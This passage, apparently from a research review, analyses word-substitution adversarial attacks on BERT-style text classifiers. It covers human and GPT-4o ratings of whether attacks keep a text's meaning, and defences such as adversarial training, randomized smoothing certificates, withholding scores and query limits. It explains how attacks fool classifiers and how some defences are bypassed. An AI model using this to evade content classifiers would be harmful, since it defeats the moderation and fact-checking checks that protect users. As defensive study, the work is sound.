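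The organisers suggest that look-alike characters fooled the annotators. That seems doubtful, since the changes were highlighted. The annotators more likely noticed the odd characters and correctly judged that the words kept their meaning. A reader might still distrust a post with strange letters, and the organisers note that their evaluation doesn't measure this.

Lewoniewski and colleagues, the OpenFact team, examined some of their own altered texts. About half of the changes introduced false information, such as "Teck was a professional maid" in place of "Teck was a professional athlete". About a quarter reversed the original statement, as in the *Grease* example. Another tenth failed for other reasons, including stray French words and nonsense. About 15% fully preserved the meaning.

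### Reconciling 82.5% with 11%

OpenFact's fact-checking texts apparently came from CLARE, so the 11% figure doesn't apply to BERT-Attack. Nobody rated a random sample of BERT-Attack's texts in the competition.

Differences between tasks explain part of the gap. A long news article repeats its message, so changing one word rarely alters its meaning, while a fact-checking claim may contain only one fact. The BODEGA figure falls from 82.5% to 75% when only fact-checking is counted.

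Most of the remaining gap probably comes from comparing the best texts with random ones. The rating rules also differed. The competition's guidelines gave a changed name, year or place as an example of changed meaning, even if the change didn't affect whether the evidence supported the claim. The BODEGA analysis accepted small changes of meaning that were unlikely to affect the label.

The best guess is that BERT-Attack preserves the meaning of random fact-checking texts much closer to 11% of the time than 75%. The three word-replacement attacks in the competition all scored between 7% and 14%, and BERT-Attack chooses its words in much the same way. It might do somewhat better because it sometimes replaces only a punctuation mark, as in 8 of the 20 best fact-checking texts. The share of texts that keep their correct label could be higher than the share that keep their meaning.

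### The case against synonym attacks

Morris and colleagues argued in 2020 that human studies should ask raters whether the changes preserve the meaning of a text, rather than whether the two texts are "similar", as earlier studies had. Two long reviews that differ by three words are similar even if those words reverse the opinion. Morris and colleagues had raters answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and required an average of at least 4.

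TextFooler's altered texts averaged 3.28 for keeping their meaning, and the 2018 genetic attack's averaged 2.70. In one successful TextFooler attack, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". For half of TextFooler's texts, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered version than in the original. People shown a mixture of real and altered film-review sentences could tell which was which 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

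*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) reports a larger survey, in which 378 participants rated more than 3,000 texts, including altered texts from nine attacks. They identified 60.3% of the altered texts as computer-altered. How much this hurts an attacker depends partly on how often people also suspect unaltered texts.

Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to set the strict similarity limits described earlier. With those limits, TextFooler's average rating for preserved meaning rose to 4.06 on IMDB and 4.18 on MR, but reached only 3.94 on Yelp, just below their standard. Under these limits, the attack's success rate was only 5% to 15% across five datasets.

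Some of the remaining successes are real errors. BERT's prediction changed from negative to positive when "film" became "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd". The 5% to 15% figure is more likely to understate BERT's weakness than to overstate it, because strict limits exclude good replacements along with bad ones and TextFooler's search doesn't try every combination.

Hauser and colleagues tested TextAttack's version of BERT-Attack. They showed crowd workers 100 word swaps from each of four attacks without context, then another 100 with a few surrounding words. The workers rated their agreement that each swap preserved the meaning from 1 to 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

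| Attack | Average rating, words alone | Average rating, with context | Swaps rated above 5, with context | Estimated share of valid successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% | About 4% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% | Slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% | Under 2% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% | About 1% |

The two attacks that take their replacement words from BERT scored worst for keeping the meaning. Their scores rose slightly with context, while the score for PWWS, which uses dictionary synonyms, fell by more than a point. That drop makes sense because a dictionary synonym may have the right meaning in general but the wrong one in a particular sentence.

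The last column comes from a calculation. Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every swap in the text is valid. If $p(i)$ is the share of successful texts with $i$ swaps and $q$ is the share of valid swaps, they estimate the share of valid attacks as

$$\sum_i p(i)\, q^i$$

With $q = 0.07$, a text with one swapped word has a 7% chance of being valid, and a text with two has about a 0.5% chance. Nearly all the valid attacks in the estimate therefore change only one word.

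BERT-Attack's success rate fell from 79.4% to 20.7% on AG News and from 93.5% to 49.5% on Yelp in the test described earlier, which required every replacement to be close to the original word in TextFooler's word vectors. Even this limit is lenient, since the workers accepted only about a quarter of TextFooler's swaps.

### Where the critics may go too far

The formula assumes that swaps are independent, so that a good swap is equally likely in every text. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but argue that the assumption makes their estimate too generous, partly because the more changes a text has, the less willing people are to say it has kept its meaning.

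A stronger reason to think the estimate is too low is that a random sample of swaps draws more from heavily altered texts, because those texts have more swaps. Suppose five successful texts have one good swap each and another five have ten bad swaps each. Then 5 of the 55 swaps are good, or 9%, and the formula gives a valid share of about 4.5%, although the true share is 50%. Real texts are unlikely to divide this neatly, but those that need only one change probably do contain better swaps, since the attack stopped before reaching weaker words. Rating whole texts would have avoided this problem.

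The rating question is also stricter than the standard definition of an adversarial example, which requires only that the correct label stay the same. AG News sorts stories by topic, so replacing one country's name with another in an election story changes its meaning but leaves its correct label as "World". The stricter question is probably the main reason the critics found so few valid attacks, even though people in the 2020 study still labelled 85% of altered film reviews correctly.

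The original program's antonym filter, which TextAttack's version lacks, might also have improved the ratings on Yelp, though not on AG News.

Lewoniewski and colleagues defend their own attack with a related argument. Texts in their five datasets average about six sentences, so most of a text's meaning can survive a bad change in one sentence. This argument is reasonable for news articles but much weaker for fact-checking, where the changed sentence may be the claim itself.

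Whether a change is valid also depends on what the attacker wants. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone distributing an illegal PDF, whose readers know that the file has been altered and don't mind. A propagandist could also generate ten altered posts, read them and publish the only good one. A classifier is therefore still not safe when few of the altered texts are valid, though attacking it takes more work.

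These objections make the estimate of under 2% a less reliable measure of BERT-Attack's real success rate, but they don't account for the direct finding that crowd workers accepted only 7% of its swaps when they saw them in context.

### Why similarity scores miss these changes

Most attacks check meaning with a sentence encoder, and the simplest kind averages the vectors of the words in a text. Replacing one word in a text of $n$ words then moves the average by only $1/n$ of the difference between the old and new word vectors. If that difference has length $d$ and is perpendicular to the original average $u$, the cosine similarity between the two texts is

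$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \left(\dfrac{d}{n\,\lVert u \rVert}\right)^2}}$$

If $d$ is three times the length of $u$, the similarity is 0.96 for a 10-word text and 0.9999 for a 200-word text. The Universal Sentence Encoder is more complicated, but length has a similar effect. A fixed threshold therefore allows much worse replacements in a long review than in a short headline.

Antonyms cause a second problem. An encoder that learns from context may give them similar vectors, which makes $d$ small as well.

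A strict similarity threshold does not guarantee that people will think a swap keeps the meaning. BAE requires a similarity of 0.936 between whole texts, compared with 0.2 for TextAttack's BERT-Attack, yet people rated its swaps the worst of the four attacks. Hauser and colleagues did find that swaps with higher similarity scores were more likely to satisfy people, but the scores are not reliable enough to approve an individual text.

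Xu and colleagues report more favourable results for automatic semantic scores, which generally agreed with human judgements in comparisons of whole attacks. BLEU, an older measure that counts shared word sequences, did worse. It gave HotFlip a high score on Yelp reviews where people thought the meaning had changed. Distinguishing a good attack from one that produces incoherent text is easier than detecting a small change in meaning, such as "1986" becoming "1987".

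BLEURT, the network that supplies BODEGA's semantic score, should be better at this because its training included contradictory sentences, but the competition results suggest it isn't good enough. MMU_NLP's texts scored 0.78 and kept their meaning 96% of the time, while TextTrojaners' texts scored 0.84 and kept it 7% of the time. BLEURT seems to lower the score more for strange characters that people can read easily than for ordinary words that make a claim false.

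Lewoniewski and colleagues attribute the gap between their automatic scores and human ratings to BLEURT's lower sensitivity and to the way BODEGA averages scores over parts of a text. For fact-checking, BODEGA scores the evidence and the claim separately and takes the mean, which hides damage to the claim, the part that matters most. If an attack changes only the claim and the untouched evidence scores 1, an overall score of 0.82 means the claim scored just 0.64.

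Przybyła and colleagues tried two other automatic measures and found no decisive evidence that either was better than BLEURT. They say finding the right weights for each kind of text would require a new study with human raters.

### Using language models as raters

A language model can label the altered text directly, which tests more closely whether the victim classifier made a mistake. The experiments in *LBA* used GPT-4o for this, and ten volunteers separately labelled 50 altered texts per attack from each of two datasets. The table shows the share of altered texts that GPT-4o and the volunteers labelled correctly.

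| Label-only attack | MR: GPT-4o | MR: volunteers | IMDB: GPT-4o | IMDB: volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 genetic attack | 60.6% | 62.8% | 61.0% | 64.4% |
| TextHoaxer | 66.1% | 66.0% | 88.8% | 88.6% |
| LeapAttack | 65.5% | 67.5% | 88.9% | 86.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 62.4% | 65.2% | 89.3% | 88.3% |
| LBA | 66.2% | 70.4% | 91.9% | 90.6% |

GPT-4o and the volunteers were within five points of each other in every case, and both ranked LBA first and the genetic attack last. But the volunteers rated different texts, which came from attacks with larger query budgets. Those texts should be easier to label, so the close agreement may be partly luck.

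This method would catch "terrible" in place of "superb", which a similarity score can miss. But the rater is itself a classifier. If GPT-4o gives an altered review the wrong label, either the edits have changed the opinion in the review or the attack has also worked on GPT-4o, and only a person can tell which. GPT-4o is also old by 2026 standards, so newer models may be better raters.

An altered text can also be hard to understand even when it is labelled correctly. GPT-4o labelled nearly all of LBA's altered Yelp reviews correctly but rated only 32.4% of them as fully understandable. On AG News, it labelled 87.4% correctly and rated 15.5% as fully understandable. Most of these texts would still count as successful adversarial examples by the standard definition.

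## Attacks on defended classifiers

Nearly all the classifiers in these experiments were trained normally and had no defenses. An operator who expects attacks can retrain the classifier to resist them, or make it harder for attackers to learn from its outputs.

### Training on altered texts

Adversarial training adds altered texts to the training data and keeps their original labels. Li and colleagues tried this in 2020 on MNLI sentence pairs. They ran BERT-Attack on the training set, fine-tuned the classifier further on the results, and attacked it again. After-attack accuracy rose from 7.9% to 23.1%, while accuracy on unaltered texts fell only from 85.1% to 84.6%. The attack also had to change more words (10.5% instead of 8.8%). It still succeeded on 73% of the texts the classifier had classified correctly, compared with 91% before.

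The RoBERTa classifier in the CheckThat! 2024 competition was trained similarly. Przybyła and colleagues fine-tuned it for one pass through the data, ran BERT-Attack on the training texts, and fine-tuned it for a second pass on the originals plus every altered text that had fooled it. Lewoniewski and colleagues then attacked it with OpenAttack's default BERT-Attack and with BAm, their version with twice as many candidates.

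| Task | BERT: success, queries | Retrained RoBERTa: success, queries | Retrained RoBERTa: success with BAm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 69%, 80 | 39%, 120 | 46% |
| Biased news | 96%, 615 | 67%, 1,744 | 74% |
| COVID-19 | 75%, 158 | 70%, 194 | 78% |
| Rumours | 43%, 763 | 41%, 937 | 48% |
| Fact-checking | 78%, 146 | 79%, 162 | 84% |

The default attack did much worse against RoBERTa on propaganda and biased news, but about as well on the other tasks. The organisers found an even lower rate for propaganda, 32%, in their own run.

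It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the adversarial training, because RoBERTa is also a different model from BERT. The competition didn't include a RoBERTa classifier with ordinary training, which would have separated the two effects. Two details suggest that the training is not the whole explanation. For biased news, the organisers were able to attack only 6,000 of the 60,235 training texts, yet success fell by 29 points, while for fact-checking they attacked all 172,763 with no gain in robustness. DeepWordBug's success also dropped from 36% to 17% on propaganda, although BERT-Attack's output would have taught the classifier little about misspellings.

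Fact-checking may have gained nothing because many of the extra training texts had wrong labels. If BERT-Attack changes "1986" to "1987" in a true claim and the claim keeps its old label, training on it teaches the classifier to ignore the year.

More persistent attacks still fooled the retrained model. OpenFact, the winning team, succeeded on 93% of propaganda texts, compared with 97% for BERT. TextTrojaners reached 97%, but needed 10,287 queries per text instead of 4,097.

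### Eleven defences under the same rules

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared eleven defences for a BERT classifier. Each attack was allowed 50 candidates per word, had to keep a similarity of at least 0.84, and could change at most 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB. The table shows accuracy before and after BERT-Attack for six of the defences.

| Defence | AG News | IMDB |
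|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5%, 27.2% | 92.1%, 5.8% |
| Altered texts added to the training data | 94.4%, 42.9% | 91.9%, 7.4% |
| TA-VAT (shifted embeddings) | 94.8%, 45.0% | 93.0%, 19.2% |
| FreeLB (shifted embeddings) | 94.7%, 43.9% | 93.0%, 21.7% |
| FreeLB++ (larger shifts) | 95.1%, 41.8% | 93.2%, 39.9% |
| SAFER (random synonyms) | 94.3%, 39.3% | 91.5%, 38.5% |
| RanMASK (random masks) | 91.7%, 49.5% | 92.3%, 36.0% |

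FreeLB and its relatives don't generate altered texts. They shift the embeddings during training and look for parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \leq \epsilon} L\bigl(f_\theta(X+\delta),\, y\bigr)\right]$$

where $X$ holds the embeddings of a text, $\delta$ is the shift and $L$ is the classifier's error. Gradient steps find the most harmful shift of size at most $\epsilon$, and training then reduces the error at that point. The defender owns the classifier, so gradients are no obstacle. FreeLB++, which Li, Xu and colleagues introduced, drops the limit $\epsilon$ and takes more steps.

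They conclude that FreeLB++ beats the other defences by a large margin. That is true against TextFooler, where it raised accuracy on AG News from 19.1% to 51.5%, while the next-best defence reached 38.6%. Against BERT-Attack, it came seventh of the eleven on AG News, behind ordinary FreeLB. On IMDB, it led SAFER by 1.4 points on 1,000 texts, a difference that could easily be chance.

None of the defences stopped BERT-Attack. It succeeded on 46% of AG News texts against RanMASK and on 57% of IMDB reviews against FreeLB++. But the defences did make the attack harder. On IMDB, its queries rose from 412 per review to 697 against FreeLB++ and 1,813 against RanMASK.

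### Newer defences and larger models

The 2025 successors to this benchmark omit BERT-Attack, although the TextAttack library they use includes it. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) tested eight defences on six datasets against TextFooler and TextBugger, which mixes misspellings with word replacements. On the short film reviews of SST-2, TextFooler left an undefended BERT with 6.6% accuracy. FreeLB raised this to 8.6%, and another defence, TTSO, raised it to 41.6%. TTSO added about 10% to the training time of a RoBERTa classifier, while PGD, another method that shifts embeddings, took more than six times as long as ordinary training.

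TTSO divides the logits by a temperature $T = 10$ during training. With two labels, this raises the logit lead needed for 92% confidence from 2.44 to 24.4. If the classifier reports probabilities without this division after training, a lead of 24.4 rounds to exactly 100% in 32-bit floating point, and masking a word may not change the probability the attacker sees.

Wang and Lin know about this problem, which they call an "illusion of robustness", and regard TTSO as a remedy for it. But TextFooler and TextBugger both rely on scores here, so the results don't show whether the classifier is more robust or its scores have become uninformative. A label-only attack would be a better test. Wang and Lin's own variant, TTSO++, adds half the entropy of the prediction to the temperature. With two labels, the temperature rises from 10 to at most 10.35, so TTSO++ is nearly the same as TTSO.

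They left out generative language models because Llama 3 and Phi-3 classified ordinary texts less accurately than BERT in preliminary tests. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, did include one, Qwen2.5. Their defence, PURE, takes the vectors for all the tokens in a text, finds the direction $v_1$ in which they are largest overall, and removes it:

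$$X \leftarrow X - (X v_1)\, v_1^{\top}$$

They expect the remaining vectors to be more evenly spread, leaving fewer directions in which a small shift can change the predicted label. On SST-2, PURE raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 6.3% to 30.4%. For Qwen2.5, it rose only from 5.7% to 9.1%, and accuracy on unaltered texts fell by two points. Removing three directions raised Qwen2.5's accuracy under attack to 13.2%. Wang and colleagues suggest that harmful changes are spread over more directions in larger generative models. They also found that adding altered texts to BERT's training data helped little beyond about three or four per original.

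Other recent defences work on the input text instead of the classifier. *ExplainableGuard* (2025) has a language model repair a suspicious text before classification and explain its corrections, but reports that an earlier system, LLAMOS, blocks more attacks on SST-2. *RTD-Guard* (2026) looks for replaced words without access to the classifier's weights. Its tests include BAE, the attack most like BERT-Attack.

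Purification methods randomly mask or blur parts of a text and have a model fill them in. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, lists three for text classifiers and finds no published attack designed to get past them. Researchers have already built such attacks for images. Until someone does the same for text, the reported gains apply only to attackers who don't know the defence is there.

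### What a certificate guarantees

All these results depend on the attack used, and a better search might change more labels. A certificate instead proves that no change of a stated kind can alter the classifier's label for a particular text.

For large classifiers, the usual way to get one is randomized smoothing. The defender makes many random copies of a text, classifies each and returns the majority label. In RanMASK, which Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, describe, each copy masks most of the words. Let $p_c(x)$ be the share of all possible masked copies that get label $c$. If the text has $h$ words, each copy leaves $k$ visible and the attacker changes at most $d$, then

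$$p_c(x) - p_c(x') \leq \beta\Delta, \qquad \Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{h-d}{k}}{\binom{h}{k}}$$

$\Delta$ is the chance that a random copy shows at least one changed word. The other copies are the same for the original and attacked texts, so their labels can't change. $\beta$ is the share of the affected copies that had label $c$ before the attack, and setting it to 1 is always safe. If $p_c(x) - \beta\Delta$ is above 0.5, label $c$ keeps its majority.

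The nine-word sentence "The acting was superb and the story moved quickly" has 84 possible copies with three words visible in each. Suppose the classifier labels 76 of them positive.

| Words changed | Copies that show a changed word | Positive copies left, at worst | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 48 of 84 (57%) | Yes |
| 2 | 49 | 27 of 84 (32%) | No |

No single replacement can therefore change the label, whether the new word comes from a dictionary, is suggested by BERT or is a random string of letters. The certificate doesn't cover the two replacements that BERT-Attack made in the earlier example, so they might still change it.

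Longer texts have too many copies to count, so the defender samples some at random and calculates a lower limit for $p_c(x)$. If 100 sampled copies all get the correct label, $p_c(x)$ is at least 97%, with 95% confidence. The guarantee therefore has a small chance of being wrong.

Zeng and colleagues certified more than half of AG News texts against any five changed words, and more than half of SST-2 texts against any two. The AG News result is meaningful protection because five is close to the six to seven words that BERT-Attack changed in an average AG News text in 2020.

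### Why a synonym list doesn't cover BERT's candidates

SAFER gives a guarantee of a different kind. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, allow the attacker to change every word, but only to synonyms on a fixed list. The defender replaces each word $x$ at random with a word from its neighbourhood $P_x$, which holds up to 100 related words, and takes a vote. If the attacker swaps $x$ for a listed synonym $x'$, the random copies hardly change, because the neighbourhoods of the two words mostly overlap. Let $q_x$ be the smallest overlap between $P_x$ and the neighbourhood of any listed synonym. The label is safe if

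$$p_y - p_B - 2\Bigl(1 - \prod_i q_{x_i}\Bigr) > 0$$

where $p_y$ is the vote share of the correct label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up.

Suppose "superb" and "quickly" are the only words in the example sentence with listed synonyms, and their smallest overlaps are 95% and 90%. The product is 0.855, so the correct label needs a lead of more than 29 percentage points, which a vote of 80% to 20% provides.

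BERT-Attack takes its candidate substitutions from BERT's predictions for the sentence. If it replaces "superb" with "decent" and the certificate's list doesn't contain that pair, the certificate no longer applies. Adding the pair may not help, because if the two words' neighbourhoods have no words in common, $q_x$ is zero and the required lead becomes an impossible 200 points. Ye and colleagues leave attacks that use substitutions outside the list to future work.

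SAFER certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews with a BERT classifier, but in the 2021 comparison, BERT-Attack reduced SAFER's accuracy on IMDB to 38.5%. The two figures are compatible because the attack could use words from outside the defender's list, and the comparison averaged the logits of 16 copies instead of counting votes. SAFER's accuracy on AG News also fell under TextFooler, which does use a synonym list, to 46.6% when SAFER had the attacker's list and 31.8% when it had its own.

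### What the guarantee costs

A RanMASK classifier must classify text from very few words. To certify a 44-word news item against five changed words, the defender might mask 90% of it, leaving four words visible. $\Delta$ is then 0.39, and with $\beta = 1$ the correct label must get about 90% of the vote. Four words are often enough to recognise a sports story, but they may not include the word that shows whether a film review is positive or negative.

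*MaskPure* (2024) reports that RanMASK on AG News had 96.2% accuracy and a typical certificate for one word with 40% masking, compared with 91.1% and five words with 90% masking. *CERT-ED* (2024) reports that RanMASK's accuracy on IMDB fell to chance level, 50%, with 95% of the words masked.

SAFER has the same trade-off. Using a convolutional network on IMDB and neighbourhoods of up to 20 words, it reached 88.5% accuracy on unaltered reviews and certified 65.6% of them. With up to 100 words, the figures were 88.1% and 81.2%, and with up to 1,000 words they were 67.5% and 65.1%. Very large neighbourhoods overlap more but contain too many unrelated words.

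Both methods also classify many copies of each text. The 2021 comparison used 100 copies per AG News text, which would take a lot of computation with a large language model. Smoothing still works with such models because it needs only their outputs, and *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) prefers it for that reason. *CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to language models by masking words and substituting similar ones.

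A more basic objection is that a certificate against any changed word also covers changes that should alter the label. In the nine-word example, the classifier would have to call the sentence positive even if someone replaced "superb" with "terrible". This does little harm when classifying long news articles by topic, since the topic rarely depends on one word. It would be a serious fault in fact-checking, where the classifier would have to give the same verdict even if a changed year made a true claim false.

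RanMASK's certificate also holds only if the text keeps its length, so it doesn't cover attacks like CLARE that insert and merge words. *CERT-ED* certifies against insertions and deletions too, by deleting words at random instead of masking them. It outperformed RanMASK in both accuracy and certificate size on four of five datasets.

### Withholding scores, limiting requests and spotting repeats

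A service can also change the output users see without changing its classifier. Li, Xu and colleagues came close to testing this when they compared two ways of combining the predictions for the copies of a text in SAFER and RanMASK. Averaging the logits gives an attacker a fine-grained score. With vote counting, the attacker often sees 100% both before and after a change, because nearly all copies of a lightly altered text get the same label.

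| Defence on AG News | Accuracy under TextFooler, averaged logits | Accuracy under TextFooler, votes |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% masked | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% masked | 37.9% | 47.9% |

With 5% masking, voting and averaging logits both gave 94.5% accuracy on unaltered texts, so voting's 47-point gain against TextFooler probably came mostly from depriving the attack of useful scores. Li, Xu and colleagues reached the same conclusion and advised researchers to average the logits when they want to show that a defence works. In 2021, they knew of no effective attack on voting classifiers. An attacker could now use a label-only attack such as LBA, so withholding scores mainly protects against attacks that depend on them, such as BERT-Attack.

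In the 50-query experiments described earlier, which used undefended classifiers, the query limit stopped the standard BERT-Attack on biased news. Przybyła and colleagues recommend limiting access as the first barrier against attacks, but didn't test it in their competition. A limit should work better on a classifier that already has another defence. On biased news, the default attack needed almost three times as many queries against the retrained RoBERTa as against BERT, so a limit that barely affects attacks on BERT could stop many attacks on the retrained RoBERTa.

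Neither the competition nor these comparisons of defences tested detecting a series of near-identical queries, so the case for it rests on how the attack works. A service could split every text into overlapping five-word sequences and compare them. To rank the words of a 215-word review, BERT-Attack submits copies that each have one word masked. Two of these copies would typically share 201 of the 221 different sequences they contain, or 91%, while two unrelated reviews would share almost none.

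Such a filter would easily catch the original attack, but it would also flag people who correct a draft or post the same petition. The service would also have to compare queries across accounts, in case an attacker uses several. Attacks that begin by replacing many words at random are harder to link to the original text. If they change 20% of the words, only about a third of the five-word runs stay intact. They would be easier to spot once they started restoring the original words one at a time, because each query would then differ from the last by a single word.
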